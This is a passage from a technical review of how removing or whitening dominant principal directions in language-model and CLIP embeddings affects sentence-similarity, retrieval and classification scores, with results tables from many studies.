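Suppose the punctuation vectors lie around (−10, 0) and spread mostly vertically, while the verb vectors lie around (10, 0) and spread mostly horizontally. PC1 of the whole set is horizontal because the gap between the groups is larger than the spread within them. Removing PC1 leaves the main, vertical spread of the punctuation vectors unchanged.

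Their method first sorts the token vectors into clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they stop changing. For each cluster, it then subtracts the mean, runs PCA, and removes the top directions from the cluster's vectors. The sentence embedding is the average of the altered token vectors. They used 27 clusters and removed 12 directions from each for BERT and RoBERTa, and used 10 clusters and removed 30 from each for GPT-2.

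For comparison, they also removed directions globally, as Mu and Viswanath had done, taking 15 from BERT, 25 from RoBERTa and 30 from GPT-2. The table shows Spearman correlations (×100) on STS-B, the most widely used STS dataset.

| Model | Unaltered | Global removal | Cluster-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| BERT-base | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

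Global removal accounts for most of the improvement in all three models. Clustering adds 6.6 points for GPT-2 but only 0.5 for BERT and 1.3 for RoBERTa. Its contribution also varies between datasets. It adds 5.3 points for BERT on the 2013 STS data and nothing for RoBERTa on the 2016 data.

Rajaee and Pilehvar chose the numbers of clusters and directions on a separate part of STS-B. Both methods also raised every model's score on six other datasets, so the gains don't come only from tuning. The contribution of deleting the directions is less clear. Subtracting each cluster's mean already removes the differences between cluster averages, and the STS scores measure only the combined effect of this subtraction and the deletion that follows.

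### Smaller gains for trained classifiers

Rajaee and Pilehvar also used BERT's vectors as fixed inputs to a small trained classifier. Over six tasks, including sentiment and grammatical acceptability, the average score was 61.2 with unaltered vectors, 62.1 after global removal and 63.2 after cluster-based removal. The total gain is 2.0 points, compared with 18.6 for BERT on STS-B. The scales differ, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

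This is probably because a classifier, unlike cosine similarity, can learn to give an unhelpful direction little weight. Mu and Viswanath argue something similar about neural classifiers, and they found in a preliminary experiment that such networks effectively learned to subtract the mean. Yet deleting the top directions improved results for 34 of their 40 combinations of classifier, dataset and word vectors.

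Removing directions adds no information to the vectors, so those gains probably come from making the classifier easier to train. On two of the six tasks, Rajaee and Pilehvar's classifier reached good scores in fewer passes over the data.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) give more support to this reading in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*. They took vectors from every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and averaged each word's vectors over 50 to 200 Wikipedia sentences. They then compared removing the top 1% of directions with z-scoring, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Z-scoring can be reversed exactly, so it deletes no information.

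On word similarity and analogy tasks with cosine similarity as the readout, removing the top directions matched or beat every other single method in most layers. It helped most consistently in the lower layers and did little in the top two layers of RoBERTa and XLNet. Combining two of the methods worked best overall.

The ranking changed when a classifier was trained on six sentence-level tasks. Removing directions matched or slightly beat the raw vectors but never beat z-scoring. In XLNet's last layer, z-scoring raised accuracy on one task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, from 66.6 to 82.2. The raw vectors already contained the information, but the classifier failed to learn to use it while the coordinates had such unequal scales.

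### Multilingual models

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was trained on text in 104 languages, with no labels linking translations to each other. In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) applied the cluster-based method to mBERT, using 7 clusters and 12 directions per cluster. They computed the clusters and directions separately for each dataset in one test, and from English alone in another. The scores are Spearman correlations (×100) on STS pairs.

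| Languages of the pair | Unaltered | Own directions removed | English directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–Arabic | 51.8 | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| Spanish–Spanish | 64.2 | 70.9 | 65.7 |
| Arabic–English | 10.6 | 23.1 | 19.4 |
| Spanish–English | 31.3 | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| Turkish–English | 17.8 | 25.6 | 19.9 |

Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that the dominant directions hold similar information in different languages, but the table only partly supports this. Removing the English directions gives 84% of the gain on Spanish–English pairs and 70% on Arabic–English pairs, but one sentence in each of these pairs is English. It gives 8% of the gain when both sentences are Arabic and 23% when both are Spanish. Much of the information in the dominant Arabic directions seems to be specific to Arabic.

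Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, compared setting unusually large coordinates to zero, cluster-based removal, and whitening. Their main test, Tatoeba, measures how often cosine similarity between a model's vectors identifies the English translation of a sentence in one of 36 languages. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, had an accuracy of 50.4% with unaltered vectors. Zeroing its single largest coordinate raised this to 53.0%, and zeroing 18 large coordinates raised it to 60.1%. Cluster-based removal reached 69.0% and whitening 70.0%. For mBERT, cluster-based removal raised accuracy from 37.5% to 45.8%, and whitening raised it to 45.1%.

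So a few large coordinates account for only part of the problem, and correcting whole directions helps considerably more. Whitening only shrinks the dominant directions, yet on this test it worked about as well as deleting them, so reducing their influence on cosine similarity was apparently enough. On STS the two methods were also close for XLM-R, but for mBERT whitening did worse than deletion on some language pairs and slightly lowered the Turkish–English score.

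Hämmerl and colleagues computed both treatments from the test sentences, which is a practical drawback. The treatments also left much of the misalignment between languages in place. In plots of XLM-R's vectors, Arabic and English sentences formed almost separate clouds, and the treatment brought the clouds closer together without matching their shapes.

The unwanted variation can be the language a sentence is written in. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used Llama-2-7B embeddings to compare each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in the same language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36% of comparisons. To isolate language, they took sets of translations in 15 languages and subtracted each set's average, which removes most of the shared meaning. They then deleted the 14 strongest directions in what was left.

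Lin and colleagues deleted directions inside the running model, at several successive layers, so their gains aren't directly comparable with those from altering stored vectors. With one common prompt, the deletions raised the score on Tatoeba from 13.0 to 47.9 and the average over 208 tests within single languages from 43.8 to 51.1. They chose the directions by language, whereas ordinary PCA would pick up language only if language dominated the variance.

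### Frequency, sentence structure and verb tense

Rajaee and Pilehvar found several kinds of linguistic information in the removed directions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, so these directions hold more than noise.

Removing dominant directions makes the nearest neighbours of a token's vector depend less on sentence structure. "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." have the same structure but different meanings, and the vectors of their full stops are close together. To measure this, Rajaee and Pilehvar took 200 groups of six sentences, where the sentences in a group share a structure but not a meaning. For full stops, commas, "the" and "of", they calculated the share of a token's nearest neighbours that came from its own group. With random neighbours, this share would be about 0.4%. The actual share was higher, and it dropped when they removed the dominant directions of each cluster.

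This helps explain the gains on STS. An averaged sentence embedding gives full stops and articles as much weight as nouns. If the vectors for full stops and articles mostly reflect sentence structure, two sentences with the same structure will score as similar whatever they are about.

Rajaee and Pilehvar also examined verb tense. They used SemCor, a collection of about 37,000 sentences in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. For verbs with several senses, they measured the average distance between two occurrences of the same verb, before and after removing the top directions.

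| Model | Same tense, same sense | Same tense, different sense | Different tense, same sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, before | 48.82 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
| GPT-2, after | 9.32 | 9.53 | 9.49 |
| BERT, before | 13.44 | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| BERT, after | 10.31 | 10.50 | 10.32 |
| RoBERTa, before | 5.89 | 6.31 | 6.86 |
| RoBERTa, after | 4.78 | 5.00 | 4.89 |

Before removal, changing a verb's tense moved its embedding further than changing its meaning did. In BERT, a different tense added 1.43 to the distance and a different meaning added 0.80. After removal, meaning had the larger effect in all three models, which leads to better scores on a test of meaning.

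But the reversal came mainly from losing tense information. In BERT, the extra distance for a different tense fell from 1.43 to 0.01. The extra distance for a different sense also fell, from 0.80 to 0.19, or from 6% to 2% of the distance between occurrences that match in both sense and tense. RoBERTa shows a milder version of this pattern. The deleted directions therefore held some information about word sense as well as tense. Deleting them made sense differences larger relative to tense differences, but it also removed part of the sense information that the procedure was supposed to bring out.

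Vectors above the input layer also encode word frequency. In plots of mBERT's vectors along the top two directions, words of similar frequency cluster together in English, Spanish and Arabic, and the clustering fades after those directions are removed. Rare words lie near the origin in mBERT but far from it in the English BERT.

The dominant directions of these models make cosine similarity a worse measure of meaning. They reflect word frequency, sentence structure and tense, and they are strong enough to obscure smaller differences in meaning. They can still hold information that other tasks need. A direction that encodes tense can only hurt performance on STS, but removing it would presumably lower the score on a task that asks when an event took place.

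### Tests on newer models

Anisotropy persists in large models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured it in six recent models and found about 60 times more in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, than in the next most anisotropic model. Whether removing directions still helps seems to depend on whether the model has been trained as an embedding model.

Most recent tests use MTEB, a large collection of embedding benchmarks, or its multilingual extension, MMTEB. Both collections mix two kinds of readout. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that the classification tasks train a new classifier on the embeddings, while the retrieval and STS tasks compare embeddings by cosine similarity.

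In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three models that had not been trained to produce embeddings: Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They obtained embeddings by prompting each model to sum up a text in one word and taking the last vector. When they passed these embeddings through the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens were frequent ones, such as commas, "the" and "a", whatever the text was about. Word frequency had interfered with word2vec embeddings in a similar way.

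Their remedy removes directions of the unembedding matrix rather than the principal directions of the embeddings. They ranked these directions by how strongly each affects the token scores, then dropped the strongest and weakest and kept the middle half. Qwen2.5's STS score rose from 63.0 to 69.5, and its average over 49 datasets rose from 50.1 to 54.6. Llama-3.1, which started higher, gained 1.5 points on STS.

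Surprisingly, most of the benefit came from removing the weakest directions in this ranking. Dropping only the weakest half raised Qwen2.5's average to 53.2, while dropping only the strongest half lowered it to 47.5. This is consistent with the earlier results, which ranked directions by variance, but it means that "dominant" must be defined relative to either the vectors themselves or the matrix applied to them.

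Wu and colleagues also whitened Qwen2.5's embeddings and halved their dimensions, using principal directions from a separate dataset. The average rose to 53.0 and the STS score to 67.2. The old finding therefore holds for this model, but the STS gain of about 4 points is much smaller than the 18.1 points BERT gained on STS-B from global removal.

The results are different for models with embedding training. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) applied nine treatments to five such models in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*. The table gives the change in the average score over 333 to 462 MMTEB tasks, in percentage points. Each treatment ends by rescaling the vectors to length 1. They also have length 1 before treatment, so a mean of length 0.85 is a very large shared component.

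| Model | Length of mean | Centred | Centred, PC1 removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

The effect of removing PC1 from centred vectors is the difference between the third and fourth columns, which is 0.47 points for Snowflake-m and at most 0.05 in either direction for the other four. In those four models, nearly all of the small benefit comes from subtracting the mean. Removing two or three directions instead of one changed little, with results between −0.12 and +0.92 points.

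Whitening hurt all five models, though it had helped Qwen2.5. One possible reason is that embedding models are already trained to produce vectors that work with cosine similarity. The procedures also differed. Ren and colleagues kept every dimension, so their whitening amplified the weakest directions and any noise in them, while Wu and colleagues discarded half the dimensions.

Removing PC1 can also hurt performance when the texts change. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed it from embeddings of US Supreme Court case summaries. This helped in most settings for the E5 family of embedding models, but results for other models were inconsistent, and some were worse than without the removal. When the study computed PC1 on its own documents and removed it from embeddings of other texts, MTEB scores fell sharply. Apparently, a direction that mostly hurts performance on one collection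 can carry distinctions that matter in another.

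## Removing the most and least elongated directions after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reverse the effect of deleting the dominant directions. The deletion raises the sentence-similarity scores of pre-trained BERT and RoBERTa, but Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found that it lowers the scores after the models are fine-tuned on the task. They also deleted as many as 700 of the 768 directions, starting with the weakest, with surprisingly little damage. They concluded that fine-tuning concentrates the knowledge a task needs in the dominant directions. Their data support the reversal well but only partly support this conclusion.

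### The same treatments before and after fine-tuning

The study fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on the STS-B dataset. One network encoded both sentences in a pair (a Siamese design), and training brought the cosine similarity of their averaged vectors closer to the human rating. Every test used this cosine similarity as the pair's score, so the readout is the same before and after fine-tuning and has no weights that could adapt to the removal of a direction.

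The researchers took the treatments from their earlier work on pre-trained models. They centred the vectors, either all together or separately within 27 clusters of similar token vectors. They then removed the top 12 directions, computed either from all the vectors (global removal) or from each cluster. They also removed the 100 or 700 weakest directions, but only from the fine-tuned models. The table gives Spearman correlations (×100) on the STS-B development set.

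| Treatment | BERT, pre-trained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pre-trained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.14 | 84.41 | 33.99 | 81.08 |
| Centred | 59.70 | 84.94 | 37.66 | 81.34 |
| Clustered and centred | 67.73 | 80.10 | 60.32 | 76.03 |
| Top 12 removed globally | 69.20 | 82.14 | 65.99 | 79.71 |
| Top 12 removed per cluster | 74.01 | 64.43 | 73.86 | 60.96 |
| Weakest 100 removed globally | – | 84.93 | – | 81.66 |
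| Weakest 700 removed globally | – | 82.93 | – | 78.59 |
| Weakest 100 removed per cluster | – | 77.87 | – | 73.19 |
| Weakest 700 removed per cluster | – | 75.10 | – | 71.39 |

Fine-tuning raises the STS score by 30 points for BERT and 47 for RoBERTa, and greater isotropy can't explain this. On the I(W) measure of isotropy, where 1 means a perfectly even spread, fine-tuned BERT scores 0.004. Removing the dominant directions from each cluster brings pre-trained BERT to 0.83, yet its STS score is ten points lower than fine-tuned BERT's. The [CLS] vectors of the fine-tuned models are even less isotropic in most layers.

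Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that the dominant directions carry essential knowledge about the task, because removing 12 of them lowers performance while removing 700 weak ones has little effect. They leave open whether the model learned this knowledge during fine-tuning or already had it in a less prominent form.

They also conclude that fine-tuning increases the number of dominant directions. After global removal of 12 directions, I(W) is 0.59 for pre-trained BERT and 0.22 for fine-tuned BERT. For RoBERTa, the values are 0.86 and 0.18. A larger number of elongated directions therefore seems to remain in the fine-tuned models. This evidence is indirect, because I(W) also falls when vectors get longer, and fine-tuning may have changed their length. A list of eigenvalues would have been a better test.

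The vectors are centred before any directions are removed, so the effect of removal has to be measured against the centred vectors. The next table therefore compares global removal with centring alone, and per-cluster removal with clustering and centring alone.

| Directions removed | BERT, pre-trained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pre-trained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12, globally | +9.5 | −2.8 | +28.3 | −1.6 |
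| Weakest 700, globally | – | −2.0 | – | −2.8 |
| Top 12, per cluster | +6.3 | −15.7 | +13.5 | −15.1 |
| Weakest 700, per cluster | – | −5.0 | – | −4.6 |

Removing the top directions helps before fine-tuning and hurts afterwards, in both models and with both methods. Some reversal is to be expected because the Siamese training, unlike pre-training, adjusted the whole network to make cosine comparisons accurate. If a strong direction had distorted those comparisons, training would have tended to correct it. The reversal shows that the top directions have become useful for cosine comparison, but it does not show that they hold most of the task information.

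### Global removal leaves most of the performance intact

In the global setting, neither deletion hurts performance much. BERT loses slightly more when the top 12 directions are removed than when the weakest 700 are, while RoBERTa loses more when the weakest 700 are removed. These gaps of about a point are weak evidence, especially as the table has only one score per setting.

Each of the top 12 directions does matter far more than each of the bottom ones. In BERT, the loss per deleted direction is about 0.23 points for the top directions and 0.003 for the bottom ones. But cosine similarity gives more weight to directions with more variance, so one would expect a difference like this in almost any elongated cloud of embeddings.

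Removing the weakest 700 directions leaves both models with about 97% of their centred score, so the top 68 are nearly sufficient for this task. The top 12 are not necessary, because BERT keeps 97% of its score without them and RoBERTa keeps 98%.

Both deletions leave directions 13 to 68 in place, as the next table shows, so we can't infer from them that the strong and weak directions hold duplicate information.

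| Deletion | Directions 1–12 | Directions 13–68 | Directions 69–768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12 | removed | kept | kept |
| Weakest 700 | kept | kept | removed |

Those 56 directions could hold nearly everything the task needs, which would keep the scores high both times even if no information were duplicated. Alternatively, the information could be spread so widely that almost any large set of directions would be enough. Deleting the top 68 directions and keeping the weakest 700 would help distinguish these possibilities, but Rajaee and Pilehvar don't report that test.

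The paper claims that the number of dominant directions grows, so removing 12, the figure from pre-trained models, may not be enough to test whether the strong directions are essential as a group. If fine-tuned BERT has, say, 40 strong directions, then 12 are less than a third of them, and a small loss would be compatible with the group being essential.

Without scores for pre-trained models, the study can't show that fine-tuning made the weak directions dispensable. Fine-tuned models tolerate the loss of 700 directions, but pre-trained models might too. The small rise after removing the weakest 100 directions from BERT comes from centring, which alone gives almost the same score (84.94 against 84.93).

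### Removal per cluster does more damage

Removing directions from each cluster separately gives better support for Rajaee and Pilehvar's interpretation. Removing the top 12 directions from each cluster lowers BERT's score by 15.7 points, while removing the weakest 700 lowers it by 5.0. The gap is similar for RoBERTa. When the top directions are removed from both the fine-tuned and pre-trained versions, fine-tuned BERT scores about 10 points lower than pre-trained BERT, and fine-tuned RoBERTa scores about 13 points lower than pre-trained RoBERTa.

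Centring each cluster alone lowers the fine-tuned models' scores by about five points, though it raised the pre-trained models' scores, probably because the clusters have changed. In a pre-trained model, a cluster may consist of punctuation marks or verbs, so its mean contains little information about a sentence's meaning. Fine-tuning seems to break up these groups. In Rajaee and Pilehvar's plots, for example, words no longer separate by frequency. If the new clusters group tokens from sentences on related subjects, subtracting a cluster's mean removes some of the information about what those sentences mean.

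The 15-point loss could come from removing different directions in different clusters, rather than from information disappearing. Each cluster has its own top directions, so removal per cluster can affect as many as 27 × 12 = 324 different directions. If two sentences mean the same thing but their tokens fall into neighbouring clusters, one may lose a component that the other keeps, which lowers their cosine similarity. The information removed from one vector may still be recoverable from its remaining components. Refitting a readout to the altered vectors could have shown how much of the loss comes from such mismatches.

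Removing the weakest 700 directions per cluster also creates mismatches, but in directions with less variance, so they should affect cosine similarity less. The comparison of 15.7 with 5.0 points therefore doesn't rule out the explanation.

Removing the weakest 100 directions globally does not lower BERT's score, but removing them per cluster lowers it by 2.2 points compared with clustering and centring alone. This is puzzling, because each cluster hardly varies along these directions. K-means usually starts from random centres, so the clusters may have differed between runs. If they did, differences of two or three points between the per-cluster scores mean little, though a loss of 15 points is still large.

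The study also covers only two models, each with little over a hundred million parameters, and takes the number of clusters and directions from work on their pre-trained versions. It includes no comparison with random directions. Rajaee and Pilehvar describe the dominant directions as carrying essential linguistic knowledge, but measured only sentence similarity. They mention other tasks, other ways of fine-tuning and the kind of knowledge in each direction as future work.

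### The strongest directions in other fine-tuned models

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, removed the top ten directions from 19 models, then scored the models by cosine similarity on seven datasets of sentence pairs. Ten of the models were contrastively trained, meaning that training pulled the vectors of matching texts together and pushed those of other texts apart. The other nine were language models without such training. Parupudi grouped the models by geometry, calling a model crowded if its single largest coordinate held more than 1% of the variance.

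| Models | Average score before removal | Change after removing the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 well-spread models (9 contrastively trained) | 0.602 | −0.014 |
| 9 crowded models (1 contrastively trained) | 0.324 | +0.093 |

The well-spread models lose 1.4 points on the scale used by Rajaee and Pilehvar, who found a similar loss for global removal. Newer fine-tuned models therefore show the same reversal, and the top directions are again useful but not necessary.

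The exceptions suggest that how crowded a model's vectors are matters more than whether it had contrastive training. E5-Mistral was trained contrastively, but its vectors are still crowded, and removing the top directions improved its score, as it did for every crowded model. Multilingual BERT falls in the well-spread group despite having no contrastive training. There is only one exception of each kind, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

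Parupudi also removed random directions as a control, which the 2021 study did not do. Some similarity measures give large coordinates less influence than cosine does, either by using only the rank order of a vector's numbers or by adding up absolute differences. On crowded models, the best of these measures for each model and dataset initially beat cosine similarity by 0.055 on average. Removing the top ten directions eliminated 87% of this advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10%. The damage to cosine similarity in these models therefore comes specifically from the dominant directions. Parupudi reports this control only for crowded models, so it is uncertain how much of the small loss in well-spread models is specific to their top directions.

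The texts can also determine what a fine-tuned model's PC1 represents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* pooled summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources, then tested how often a summary's nearest neighbour was the other source's summary of the same case. It compared deleting PC1 with a method that removes only the information identifying the source. The table shows how often the nearest neighbour was correct when the sources were Oyez and Wikipedia.

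| Model | Unaltered | PC1 removed | Source information removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 0.371 | 0.738 | 0.737 |
| E5-large | 0.489 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| MPNet | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.678 |

For the two E5 models, the deletions have almost identical effects, so PC1 probably represents little except the source. In MPNet, the source information seems to lie mostly in other directions. All three models were trained contrastively to compare texts, yet the strongest direction in the E5 embeddings was a nuisance for this task. Rajaee and Pilehvar's data came from the same dataset used for fine-tuning, which makes an unhelpful PC1 much less likely.

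### The weakest directions

A random control matters even more when researchers delete hundreds of directions. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions of text embeddings causes only minor losses in retrieval and classification. A small loss after deleting many weak directions could therefore reflect the embeddings' general robustness to losing dimensions.

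Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, ran the control on CLIP and related models. These models are trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify an image, one finds the class description whose vector is most similar to the image's. The table shows how often the correct class was among the top five out of a thousand, for the three models that had the most directions deleted.

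| Model | Directions deleted | Unaltered | Weakest deleted | Same number deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.2 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

The weakest directions clearly contribute less to this task than random ones. But even randomly deleting 40% of the dimensions lowers the largest model's score by only five points, so a large part of its tolerance doesn't depend on which directions are deleted. Rajaee and Pilehvar removed a much larger share, 91%, and random deletion on that scale would probably do far more damage. Still, without a random-deletion control, we can't say how much of the 97% that BERT retained depended specifically on keeping the top 68 directions.

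Low variance can also mean that a direction is rarely used. Grzywaczewski and colleagues found that the images with the largest components along CLIP's weak directions were mostly placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. A direction that is active for one image in ten thousand has little variance overall, but it may identify those images well. Removing it would hardly change average results on ordinary test images.

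Results for text retrieval are mixed. Zuo and Khashabi (2026), in *More Than Efficiency*, computed principal directions from the search queries of each dataset and dropped the weakest 10% from both queries and documents. Retrieval improved in 95 of 126 combinations of model and dataset (75.4%). When they computed the directions from queries and documents together, it improved in only 71 combinations (56.3%), apparently because documents vary in ways that don't matter to the people searching. Their method also centres the vectors, so the deletion may account for only part of the improvement.

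Removing directions computed from queries alone made six of the nine models worse on a dataset of programming problems. Removing directions computed from queries and documents together cut one model's retrieval score on that dataset by more than half. The weakest tenth of the directions had encoded distinctions that this task needed.

Larger deletions hurt retrieval more than the STS results would suggest. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, kept only the top directions of MiniLM, a small contrastively trained model with 384 numbers per vector. They tested it on SciFact, where the task is to find scientific papers relevant to a claim. The retrieval score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant papers near the top, fell as follows:

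| Top directions kept | Share of all directions | Change in retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 33% | −0.034 |
| 64 | 17% | −0.105 |
| 32 | 8% | −0.192 |

Rajaee and Pilehvar kept 9% of BERT's directions, and its STS score fell by about two points out of 100. When a similar share is kept in MiniLM, its retrieval score falls by 0.192 out of 1. The models and measures differ, but it makes sense for retrieval to need more directions. STS-B requires a rough ranking of sentence pairs that range from unrelated to equivalent, while retrieval requires picking out a few relevant papers from more than 5,000, many on similar subjects.

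An average score can also hide large changes in individual embeddings. On a set of film-review sentences, Loganathan and colleagues compared each sentence's ten nearest neighbours before and after the deletion. With 64 directions left, only about half of the neighbours stayed the same. Sentences with very similar neighbours kept more of them than isolated sentences did.

### Fine-tuning a model with the deletion built in

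In all of these experiments, the deletion comes after training, so the model cannot adapt to it. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead made the deletion part of the network and fine-tuned the model with it in place. They wanted to protect classifiers against adversarial attacks, which replace words with synonyms or add typing errors until the prediction changes.

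For each sentence, the PuRe method takes the matrix of last-layer token vectors, finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of their squared length, and subtracts each vector's component along it. It then weights the token vectors, without using trained parameters, and averages them into a sentence vector. PuRe doesn't centre the token vectors first, so the direction it removes is probably close to that of their average.

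For BERT-base, PuRe lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0 to 3.5 points across eight datasets. On SST2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that substitutes similar words, rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. Removing the direction without the weighting step raised it to only 10.3%, so most of the protection depends on combining the two.

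During fine-tuning, a classifier can apparently put task information outside the strongest direction. If the information had to lie along that direction, PuRe should have reduced accuracy much more. This doesn't conflict with the 2021 results, because nothing keeps task information out of the strongest direction when a model is trained without the deletion.

Wang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that removing more than one direction per sentence reduced the accuracy of encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa markedly more than removing just one. They give the following SST2 results for a decoder, a version of Qwen2.5 with under a billion parameters.

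| Directions removed per sentence | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 93.47 | 5.66 |
| Top 1 | 91.43 | 9.06 |
| Top 3 | 91.16 | 13.18 |
| Top 5 | 87.64 | 13.73 |

Removing the second and third directions barely lowers the score, but removing the fourth and fifth lowers it by 3.5 points. The token vectors of a 20-token sentence span at most 20 dimensions, so removing the five strongest takes away at least a quarter of them. The result is therefore not directly comparable to removing five of a model's 768 principal directions. The drop shows that the model can't easily compensate for a loss of that size, but it doesn't show where sentiment is encoded in the full set of embeddings.

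### Equalising directions instead of deleting them

A strong direction can be useful and still have too much influence on cosine similarity. Deleting the direction also removes its useful information, whereas whitening only reduces the direction's scale. For example, if two principal directions have variances 100 and 1, whitening divides the first component by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The query is (10, 1), and the correct match agrees with it at least roughly in both components. The table gives each candidate's cosine similarity with the query.

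| Candidate | Unaltered | First direction deleted | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), the correct match | 0.989 | 1 | 0.92 |
| (10, −0.1), wrong in the second component | 0.994 | −1 | 0.63 |
| (−10, 1), wrong in the first component | −0.980 | 1 | 0 |

With the unaltered vectors, a wrong candidate ranks first because the first component outweighs the second. After the first component is deleted, the correct match ties with a candidate that has the opposite first component. Only whitening ranks the correct match first.

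But whitening also enlarges the weakest directions. Diera, Galke and Scherp (2025), in *Isotropy Matters*, proposed Soft-ZCA to limit this. It multiplies the vectors by

W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ

where the columns of U are the principal directions, Λ holds their eigenvalues, and ε is a small positive number. Each component is divided by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ. With ε = 0.0001, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 is enlarged about 10 times, nearly the same as under full whitening. For an eigenvalue of 0.000001, the factor is about 100 instead of 1,000.

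The final Uᵀ rotates the vectors back to the original axes. Diera and colleagues studied code search, where the query is a comment in ordinary language and the result is a piece of program code. The rotation affects cosine similarity here because they whitened comments and code separately. Each set has its own principal directions, so without the rotation, the first number in a comment's vector and the first number in a code vector would refer to different directions. If all the vectors shared one whitening matrix, rotating them back wouldn't change their cosine similarities.

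The tests covered three models, one of them in two versions, and six popular programming languages. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, in which a query counts 1 if the correct code comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

| Model | Unaltered score | Gain from Soft-ZCA |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, pre-trained | 0.000 to 0.006 | 0.102 to 0.250 |
| Code Llama, pre-trained | 0.009 to 0.047 | 0.227 to 0.476 |
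| CodeBERT, fine-tuned for code search | 0.248 to 0.619 | 0.042 to 0.075 |
| CodeT5+, with contrastive pre-training | 0.537 to 0.757 | 0.000 to 0.007 |

Equalising the directions helps fine-tuned CodeBERT in every language, raising its Ruby score from 0.547 to 0.622. Full whitening (ε = 0) lowered the scores of fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5+ on most datasets, but fine-tuned CodeBERT scored highest with ε = 0.0001, which left its vectors almost perfectly isotropic. An ε this small affects only directions with very low variance. The harm from full whitening must therefore come from enlarging those directions, not from shrinking the dominant ones.

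This may explain why whitening without dropping any dimensions hurt all five embedding models that Ren and colleagues tested. A limit like ε could have changed the result, though probably not by much for models whose vectors are already fairly isotropic. CodeT5+, the most isotropic of the code models before whitening, gained almost nothing from it.

The gains for fine-tuned CodeBERT are probably somewhat overstated, because Diera and colleagues computed the whitening matrices from the full test sets and reported results for the best ε. They also didn't test deletion, so we can't compare it directly with equalising on the same fine-tuned model. But if the dominant directions held essential task knowledge, equalising would be safer because it keeps that knowledge in the vector.

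### Whitening before classification

When the readout is a trained classifier, equalising usually hurts. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, whitened the embeddings of eight models and trained new linear classifiers on seven datasets. They report lower accuracy in every case, though their own table has one exception, a rise of 0.14 points. The averages over the seven datasets are:

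| Model | Numbers per vector | Unaltered (%) | Whitened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.47 | 76.28 |
| SBERT, fine-tuned | 768 | 81.67 | 77.61 |
| SimCSE, fine-tuned | 768 | 80.10 | 76.65 |
| AnglE-BERT, fine-tuned | 768 | 79.51 | 76.98 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 1,536 | 84.45 | 77.29 |
| AnglE-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 84.30 | 70.45 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.45 | 66.24 |
| LLaMA2 | 4,096 | 81.39 | 66.40 |

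The losses occur with and without fine-tuning. On STS, by contrast, Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening helped BERT and LLaMA but generally did not help the fine-tuned models. *Just Rank* (2022) also found that whitening and removing the top directions greatly improved similarity scores, but left performance on other tasks unchanged or made it worse.

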